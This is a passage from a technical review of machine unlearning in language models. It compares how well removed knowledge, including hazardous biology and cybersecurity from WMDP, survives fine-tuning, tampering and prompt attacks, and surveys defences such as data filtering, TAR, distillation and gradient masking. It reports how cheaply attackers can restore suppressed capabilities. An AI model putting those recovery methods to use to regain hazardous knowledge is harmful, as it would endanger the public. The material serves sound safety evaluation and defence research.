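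The results varied widely with both the unlearning method and the material. Stressing key words recovered less than 10 percent of the news facts that RMU had suppressed, but 83 percent of those suppressed by subtracting an update. On the WMDP questions, it recovered 63 percent of the answers that RMU had suppressed. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that resists recovery on one kind of material will resist it on another.

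*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites work showing that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, traces of the supposedly forgotten knowledge can remain in the reasoning even after the final answer no longer contains it.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

A model's activations might show whether knowledge is gone when its answers can't. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) explains that small changes close to the output can ruin a test score while leaving the model's internal features intact. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, scoring each right answer 0.2 above the next best. If a change to the last layer lowers each right answer's score by 0.3, accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero, but every activation before that layer stays the same.

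The paper therefore measures how far the activations themselves have moved from those of the original model. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and summarizes the shift in one number, the mean PCA distance. Together with retraining, this measure separates four kinds of forgetting, which can be reversible or irreversible, and catastrophic or not. Forgetting is catastrophic when the model's general ability collapses. The paper relates these outcomes to whether unlearning changed the weights in a few places or throughout the model.

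A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The paper reports one case that seemed to qualify, though longer or better-chosen retraining might still have brought the knowledge back.

A small distance is good evidence of shallow forgetting, but a large distance is weaker evidence of deep forgetting. In the RMU example, the activations moved by 10 units and the second number did not change. RMU is designed to move activations a long way on hazardous text, but ablating a direction still recovered much of the knowledge. To interpret the distance, a developer also needs to know whether the activations moved in many directions or mainly along one.

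### Damage to other abilities

Training longer to fix shallow unlearning can badly damage the model. Zhang and colleagues followed each method through training, slightly past the recommended length, and measured both how many lost answers they could recover and how often the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. With NPO and one kind of retain term, the answers were easy to recover at first, but the model was badly damaged later in training. RMU did less damage, but further training barely made the answers harder to recover. No method came close to doing well on both measures.

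One explanation for the damage unlearning does to a model's general abilities is that the forget loss penalises every token in the text. In a question such as "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" are specific to the event. The loss also penalises the model for predicting "when", "did" and "get", which it needs for almost everything else. In the worst cases, the model ignored the prompt and produced nonsense, such as a row of full stops. Retain terms limit this damage, but only for what the retain set covers.

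Even a more precise method would have to deal with neurons shared by unrelated knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at hacking could also make it worse at questions about the Bible.

Removing a fact can also leave a convincing error in its place, giving users no sign that anything is missing. When the researchers interfered with the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author. The 7 percent pay rise in Zhang and colleagues' example is a similar mistake.

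Tests of general knowledge will not catch every side effect. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it may also weaken refusals or cause emergent misalignment. A developer who has removed a model's knowledge of hacking should also check that the model still refuses other harmful requests and behaves normally on unrelated questions.

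## How much unlearned knowledge comes back

The neurons and activations of unlearned models suggest that much of the forgotten knowledge is still there. Retraining tests this more directly, but it can also teach a model something it really had lost. Suppose a model forgets that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If someone then retrains it on that fact, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning.

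### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearned facts are still stored in a model. The researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help with the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining still raises accuracy on the remaining fifth, those facts must have stayed in the model's weights.

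Independent facts are hard to find, so the two researchers cut WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. They also used the dates of twentieth-century events and general questions from MMLU. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Their main results cover models that lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on material they should have kept.

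One can express the outcome as the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{a_{\text{retrained}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 75 percent before unlearning, 25 percent after it and 66 percent after retraining. Unlearning lowered the score by 50 points and retraining raised it by 41, so retraining reversed 82 percent of the drop.

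Deeb and Roger's own measure divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scores 75 percent after retraining, the unlearned model's 66 percent gives a recovery of 66/75, or 88 percent. This is higher than a measure that corrects for guessing would give, because it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would get about 25 percent right by guessing, which this measure would report as 33 percent recovery (25/75).

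For facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, the measure of recovered knowledge was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method. Harsher unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. In one experiment on historical dates, researchers ran RMU so hard that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25 percent, yet accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining. Researchers continue to use this retraining test on newer methods, for instance in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

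A low result is harder to interpret than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts would not bring back the others. To try to create this situation, Deeb and Roger trained invented birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then let unlearning change only the second half, so the birthdays remained in the model. They also trained the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind, to make it more likely that each fact would be hidden separately. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge in this case, but it can't be used for a skill such as coding, which doesn't break up into independent facts.

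### Facts added by fine-tuning

The birthdays also led to a correction. Deeb and Roger had generated random names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then made it unlearn them. At first, retraining recovered these facts just as it had the others. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some names turned out to appear more than once with different birthdays.

With the duplicates removed, the recovery measure dropped below 35 percent for gradient ascent with a retain term and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so the results for the first two methods are about what one would expect if the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger concluded that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look better than it is, and recommend testing on knowledge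 from pretraining.

Where a fact came from may matter because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in two models that handle images as well as text. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under NPO, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within one pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

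Chew and colleagues also note that a developer can remove a fine-tuned fact without losing any of the model's older knowledge by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact, they prove that under certain assumptions any successful forgetting must damage other knowledge. The main term in their lower bound on this damage grows with the square of the amount of forgetting required. *PULSE* (2025), another study of image-and-text models, measured a similar difference. Unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced general ability by at most about 10 percent, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90 percent.

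The origin of the facts may not explain all of this. The facts taught by fine-tuning in these experiments were mostly invented and had few links to anything else the model knew. A random birthday may be easy to remove because it is isolated, regardless of when the model learned it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to mix invented facts into pretraining, which is expensive.

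### Private information

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that recently added facts can survive unlearning too. Even if such facts are easier to remove, a company that has fine-tuned a model on customer records by mistake may not be able to rely on unlearning to erase them. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people until the models could reproduce every answer, then made the models unlearn some of the answers.

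After one version of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-weight model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and scored 100 percent for forgetting. But the training had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they stood out. The researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes from the output probabilities, without retraining. The same procedure did not improve the postcode score of a model that had never seen them. The exact figure is uncertain because the postcode test covered only five people and the scoring counted each correct character.

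NPO was more resistant, perhaps because it stops lowering an answer's probability before the answer becomes the least likely one. Even so, a wider search of the probabilities got closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did.

These results cast some doubt on whether unlearning removed the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test. Hu and colleagues recovered birth years after gradient ascent with a retain term, one of the two methods that had seemed to remove them in that test. The two studies used different models and settings, so the birthdays may really have been gone in the earlier one, but a relearning test that recovers nothing doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

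Retraining can also bring back real personal data. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 versions of unlearning on email addresses and similar details from the Enron emails, a large collection that a US regulator made public. Most versions mainly changed the model's final layers and left the activations in the middle layers largely intact, so an attacker could easily recover the details by retraining. RMU, which acts on the activations directly, held up better but made the model less useful. The researchers also tried their own method, which acts on several layers, but retraining still recovered about 30 percent of the details.

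### Sixteen steps or ten examples

Retraining would be less worrying if it took a lot of work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much it takes. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, then tested the resulting models with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

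The table shows the percentage of WMDP's biology questions answered correctly for the best version of each method. The original model scored 70%. The share recovered is calculated from these rounded scores.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
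| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, restoring more than 30 points for every unlearning method that had left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points.

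Some of these runs used the biology papers that the models had been trained to forget, so part of the recovery could be new learning. That part is probably small, because a model is unlikely to learn the answers to hundreds of questions from 128 excerpts, let alone in one step.

The TAR model had lost much of its ability to write fluently, so it is not a clear exception. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same pattern in a more recent Llama model. Modest retraining restored 27 points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of RMU. Some other unlearned models recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. A low recovery figure is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model still works.

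An attacker may not need the unlearned material to restore a model's knowledge of it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained an RMU version of the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr on ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the hazardous knowledge. RMU had lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and the retraining raised it to 61.6 percent. By the formula above, the model regained 31.7 of the 34.5 points it had lost, or 92 percent.

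### Why harmless text brings knowledge back

Researchers call this benign relearning, and they disagree about whether the text must be related to the unlearned subject. Łucki and colleagues describe their ten examples as unrelated, but a retain set usually covers neighbouring subjects, such as general biology. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related samples fully restored the knowledge that variants of RMU had suppressed, while irrelevant samples did not. Loosely related text seems to be enough, though, because retraining on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. That would make sense if the same mechanism suppressed both.

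*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tested how much models recovered when retrained on texts of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten material. Even the least relevant texts restored some of the lost knowledge, and more relevant texts restored more.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this conclusion to the design of the experiment. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through each meant a different number of training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, filler text in mock Latin worked about as well as text about wizards.

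One experiment suggests that the wording of retraining examples matters more than whether they concern the unlearned subject. A model trained on invented authors was made to unlearn ten of them. The test question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. The model was then retrained either on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test question. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the examples about the same authors restored none of the names, while the similarly worded ones quickly restored some.

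The researchers think this happens because unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases in an answer. The answers to the full-name questions used similar wording, such as "The full name of the author is", so training suppressed those words much more than the name. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed them with the right name about 90 percent of the time. Retraining on similar sentences makes the stock phrase likely again, and the model then completes it with the name.

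The target was only about ten names, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. But a smaller experiment on biochemistry learned in pretraining gave a similar result. Yoon and colleagues replaced the important terms in a forgotten passage with nonsense, so that enzymes belonged to a "family of stalactites". About 24 steps of training on this text almost fully restored the model's answers to five questions about the real passage.

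The topic may still play a part. Huang and colleagues offer a more general account based on their theory of fine-tuning. Unlearning makes a model less likely to give answers that contain the knowledge, but it may not change how likely those answers are relative to one another. Training on new text can then bring them back if it raises their probability more than that of other answers, which could happen if the text shares their subject or their wording. Huang and colleagues limit the theory to knowledge that came from fine-tuning, so it can't explain the WMDP results.

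### Unlearning compared with refusal training

If unlearning only hides knowledge, it may be no better than teaching a model to refuse. Łucki and colleagues trained one copy of Zephyr to prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous questions, and compared it with copies treated with RMU and NPO. To test what the model knew even when it would refuse, they took whichever of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability. The figures are accuracies in percent, with the share recovered in brackets.

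| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (64.4 originally) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After retraining on ten harmless examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| With a specially optimised text before the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| General knowledge, MMLU (58.1 originally) | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

RMU held up worse than refusal training against both attacks, and NPO held up better. Other studies also favour NPO. Yoon and colleagues found that, on the invented authors, refusal-trained models recovered almost everything within a few steps, while models treated with gradient ascent or NPO consistently recovered less. Hu and colleagues tested a method that teaches a model to reply that it doesn't know. The model's average error on birth years was 82 percent when they asked directly, but 3 percent when they read the probabilities of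 the digits. So some unlearning methods add protection, but not all do.

The value of this extra protection depends on the attacker, and it hardly matters against someone who has the weights. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the knowledge in all three models, including the one treated with NPO. Lermen and colleagues removed a much larger model's refusals for under $200, and nothing in these studies suggests that undoing unlearning costs much more. Still, having to undo it may be enough to stop people who download a model and use it as it is.

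To restore unlearned knowledge through a fine-tuning service, a customer must submit training data that the provider will accept. The provider can reject examples about pathogens, but examples that merely share the wording of the unlearned material look harmless. Yoon and colleagues point out that rejecting these would also turn away ordinary customers. In their tests, training an adapter restored the knowledge faster than training all the weights, so limiting customers to adapters would not help either. A provider could instead test each customer's model for the unlearned knowledge before making it available.

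Suppression is easiest to defend when users can only chat with the model. They can't retrain it, so it may not matter that the knowledge is still in the weights. In Che and colleagues' table, the best prompt attack recovered between 2 and 30 percent of the lost accuracy, far less than tampering did for every method except TAR. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports an even sharper contrast in a 6-billion-weight model. Unlearning cut the model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.2, but jailbreaks and other prompts did not restore it.

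Łucki and colleagues' optimised texts did much better, although finding them required access to the weights. With such a text before the question, the RMU model could often pick the right multiple-choice answer, but its written answers were frequently wrong and overconfident, so the multiple-choice scores overstate how much knowledge the texts recovered.

Deeb and Roger accept that a model can be safe without losing the knowledge, as long as the knowledge is hard enough to reach. But they argue that testers tend to overestimate a model's resistance to prompts, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Che and colleagues found that retraining can serve as a more cautious test, even for a model that users can reach only through a chat window. In 64 of the 65 unlearned models and checkpoints they examined, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the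 best of their five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

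## Removal designed to last

Developers who want a removal to survive retraining have four options beyond ordinary unlearning. They can filter the unwanted material out of the data before training, train the model against simulated attacks, train a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning, or confine the knowledge to a part of the network that they later delete.

### Filtering the training data

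In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. They used another language model to list key terms from the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set, then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter dropped all the others. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, ran them through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

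Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To test how long this would last, they trained the models on WMDP's forget set for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that reroutes the activations of harmful text.

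In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious. It describes 10,000 steps as modest in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. It argues that good training data is likely to be harder to obtain, because the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

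Filtering whole documents is also crude. If an article about indoor farming mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, the filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Replacing every medical token with a placeholder left the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better in larger models.

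Anthropic has tried filtering documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this cut accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent and preserved useful abilities. Filtering can therefore leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model.

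### Under $100 to reverse a filter

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, largely from the UK AI Security Institute, published a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a chatbot predicts words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights and were trained with and without virus proteins in the data.

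In the largest model, the filter lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and even the most expensive case cost only $47 to $79 in computing.

The two studies involve similar amounts of retraining, though they seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations), and recovery in the largest protein model took 14 to 24. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100 too, if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues judged their filter against other safeguards, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues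 judged theirs by how much it costs to reverse.

The availability of data is a bigger difference. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker can download what the developer left out. Instructions for making a weapon are harder to find and check. Neither study measured the cost of assembling a truly dangerous dataset, and an attacker might do it for less than it cost to build WMDP.

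Protein models can also regain some of the missing ability from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63 percent of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's original score, and 33 percent on a second set of measurements. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar results, and also signs that the excluded knowledge was already present in filtered models' activations. Viral and non-viral proteins follow many of the same rules, whereas a Wikipedia article contains little about how to handle a pathogen.

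Maiwald and colleagues suggest that reversal could become a real obstacle in much larger models, because it took three to six times as much compute in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 650 million. But training on each token takes about four times as much compute in the larger model, which could account for most of the increase. The added compute may not do much to deter someone who can afford to run a large model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that language models can help people remove such safeguards, and describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them.

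### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also make resistance to retraining part of the training goal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which stood out in Che and colleagues' tests for how little knowledge came back. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. At each step, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker might and measures how much forbidden knowledge the copy regains. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less of that knowledge, while training the model to keep its other abilities. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a long attack would take too much computing, so the program treats the change made by the attack as a fixed addition to the weights.

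The earlier example, in which one layer recalls a fact with strength $m$ and another passes it on with strength $w$, shows why this could help. Without the bias term, the right answer's score is $w\times m$ and the wrong answer's is 0. Two unlearned models both have $w=0$, so each has a 50 percent chance of being right, but $m$ is 2 in the first and 0.2 in the second. One attack step at a learning rate of 1 raises that chance to 88 percent in the first model and 50.5 percent in the second. The two models would score the same on a test before the attack, but TAR would favour the second.

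The second model resists only the attack it was trained against. When the attacker uses ten times the learning rate, the model's chance of answering correctly rises to 55 percent after one step and above 99 percent after two. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that adversarial training in general can produce models that resist the simulated attacker but fail against one with slightly different settings. They also think it takes too much computation to be practical. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of computation, was delicate, and made models less fluent.

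Claims of tamper resistance are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searching for effective settings for each attack on each model.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a broader defence that restricts fine-tuning on any subject. The developer trains the model with a secret mask over its weights, and an attacker should be unable to tell which weights the mask covers. This would also hinder people with harmless reasons to adapt the model.

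### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to separate what a model does from what it could easily relearn.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean about as well as a model could, but it still relearned the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same pattern appeared in an experiment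 where the models were meant to lose multiplication and division.

In practice, developers have no perfectly filtered teacher, so Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in the ordinary way and distilled the result into a model with random weights. In the two-layer example, the teacher might have $w=0$ and $m=2$. The student is trained only on the teacher's guesses, so nothing in its training makes $m$ large. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, in some cases almost as slowly as filtered models. Distillation helped less when the initial unlearning was poor, as with RMU, which had damaged the model's addition and subtraction and left some multiplication and division.

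Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, UNDO shrinks every weight to 40 percent of its value before adding noise. It then distils the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy performs nearly as well on the material to keep. More damage makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing, not counting the computing used to train the original model. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, while filtering requires checking all of it.

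The results were weaker on a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained. They applied a mild version of the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP. The model resisted relearning better than after ordinary unlearning, but its general knowledge score fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 percent as much text as Google used to train it.

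### Knowledge in a part that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores what it learns. During training, a mask blocks some gradients, so a given kind of text updates only a chosen part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons.

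During training, articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part of the model. For some of the other articles, the program switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles, whose labels the method treats as uncertain, updated the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a test with children's stories in two languages, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million tokens of it.

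One possible reason is that unlabelled text changes the shared weight less once labelled text has raised the reserved weight. Suppose the score for a Spanish word is the sum of the two weights. If the reserved weight is already 3 and the shared weight is 0, the model gives the word a probability of 95 percent against an alternative with a score of 0. An unlabelled sentence then changes the shared weight only about a tenth as much as it would if the model gave both words equal probability.

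Shilov and colleagues compared their methods with RMU, as did Rathi and Radford. The table shows how much retraining text each model needed to match an unfiltered model, as a multiple of what the RMU model in the same study needed.

| Method | Model and subject | Retraining text, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology articles | 254 million weights, biology | 6.5 times |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 254 million, biology | 7 times |
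| Selective gradient masking | 254 million, biology | 7 times |
| Filtering documents | 1.8 billion, medicine | 1.5 times |
| Ignoring medical tokens in the loss | 1.8 billion, medicine | 3 times |
| Replacing medical tokens | 1.8 billion, medicine | 13 times |

Filtering documents did far better in the first study than in the second, so its advantage over unlearning depends heavily on the subject, the filter and the model. The absolute amounts of training were also small. Selective gradient masking lasted 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, compared with 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, for RMU.

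Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and in the main experiment added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training once produced a model that could run with any combination of modules. Training separate filtered models for the five combinations they tested would have taken five times as much compute.

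Deleting a module had almost the same effect as filtering out its subject, and it worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. On the deleted subjects, the modular model then did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training, while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85 percent. The recovery test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is weaker evidence of durability than the tests by Shilov and colleagues. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of what was removed, as with filtering.

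These methods have to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts to move a model's existing knowledge of a subject into removable experts, which are sub-networks that handle only some of the input. Gradient masking alone can't do this, because it stops new text about the subject from changing the original parts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. The method therefore also trains the original experts to unlearn the subject and directs text about it to the new ones.

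### Lost knowledge and facts supplied again

A filter has to catch enough data to work without discarding too much useful text. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, filtering has to find nearly all the data behind a capability, and a developer who later discovers a gap has to retrain the model. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* avoided gaps by removing 8 to 9 percent of documents, but Shilov and colleagues note that more than half of what its hazard detector flagged was harmless.

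Removal tends to damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little biology along with the medicine, and Shilov and colleagues' model lost knowledge of chemistry and the environment when they used the stricter filter. Selective gradient masking preserved more knowledge of these subjects, but needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

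Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect this is because a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude, but has to have read about a laboratory technique to describe it.

Even after a lasting removal, a user can supply the facts again. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt, as it might be if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied summary together. The danger may be limited where the facts are easy to find, since a person could read the same paper. It would be greater if the model could combine many papers into a plan the user couldn't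 have made alone.

### Keeping a way back

If a removal is hard for outsiders to undo, it is just as hard for the developer to undo from the released file. To be able to reverse it, the developer needs something the file doesn't contain.

After distillation, the developer can keep the original, full model as a private checkpoint. Filtering leaves no such checkpoint, because no model was trained on the full data. The developer can create a full model by training on the filtered data first, saving that version for release, and then continuing to train privately on the withheld text. Roland and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters for the withheld subjects. With one adapter switched on, it worked about as well as their modules, but it did worse with several on together.

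The developer can run the full model on its own servers for approved virologists and publish the weights without the virology module. Switching the module on restores the capability without retraining. The module may stop working if the developer keeps training the rest of the model, and Roland and colleagues don't know how well their modules would work after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models, in which only requests from trusted users can reach a database of the sensitive facts.

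A developer who publishes the reduced model and later decides that too much was removed can publish the missing module. Once the full model is public, the developer can't take the module back.

The stored copy then has to stay secret. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model has about 49 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Anyone who stole that file could attach it to the published weights and have the full model. The withheld text also needs protection, because an attacker would need it for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code.

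The better the removal works, the more tempting the copy is to steal. Someone who can restore a capability with public data and $80 of computing has no need to steal it from a laboratory. But if retraining would cost millions, or the necessary data were unobtainable, theft could become the cheapest way to get it.

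## Checking that a removal or a rollback worked

A developer with good records can check a rollback completely by comparing the result with the earlier model. The goal of a removal is a model that matches one that never learned the material, but such a model usually doesn't exist outside experiments. Checking a removal therefore depends much more on tests and on what an outsider can see.

### Comparing a restored model with the original

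The simplest way to check a rollback is to compare the restored weights file with the original bit by bit. The developer can do this without a second copy by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Two different files practically never share a fingerprint. If the restored file's fingerprint matches the one the developer recorded before the change, every weight is the same, and so is every behaviour that depends only on the weights, including behaviours nobody thought to test.

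Even if the weights match, the model can behave differently with a new system prompt, an adapter still attached or a steering vector still switched on, so the developer has to compare those settings too.

Hardware can also cause small differences. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this by repeating the training steps of small models with at most 5.7 million weights. When they forced the software to add in a fixed order, the same type of graphics chip reproduced each step exactly, while a different type gave weights that were off by about one millionth. A developer who has lost a checkpoint could therefore try to rebuild it by repeating the training from an earlier checkpoint, using the same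 data in the same order and the same software and chips. This may not work for a large model trained on thousands of chips.

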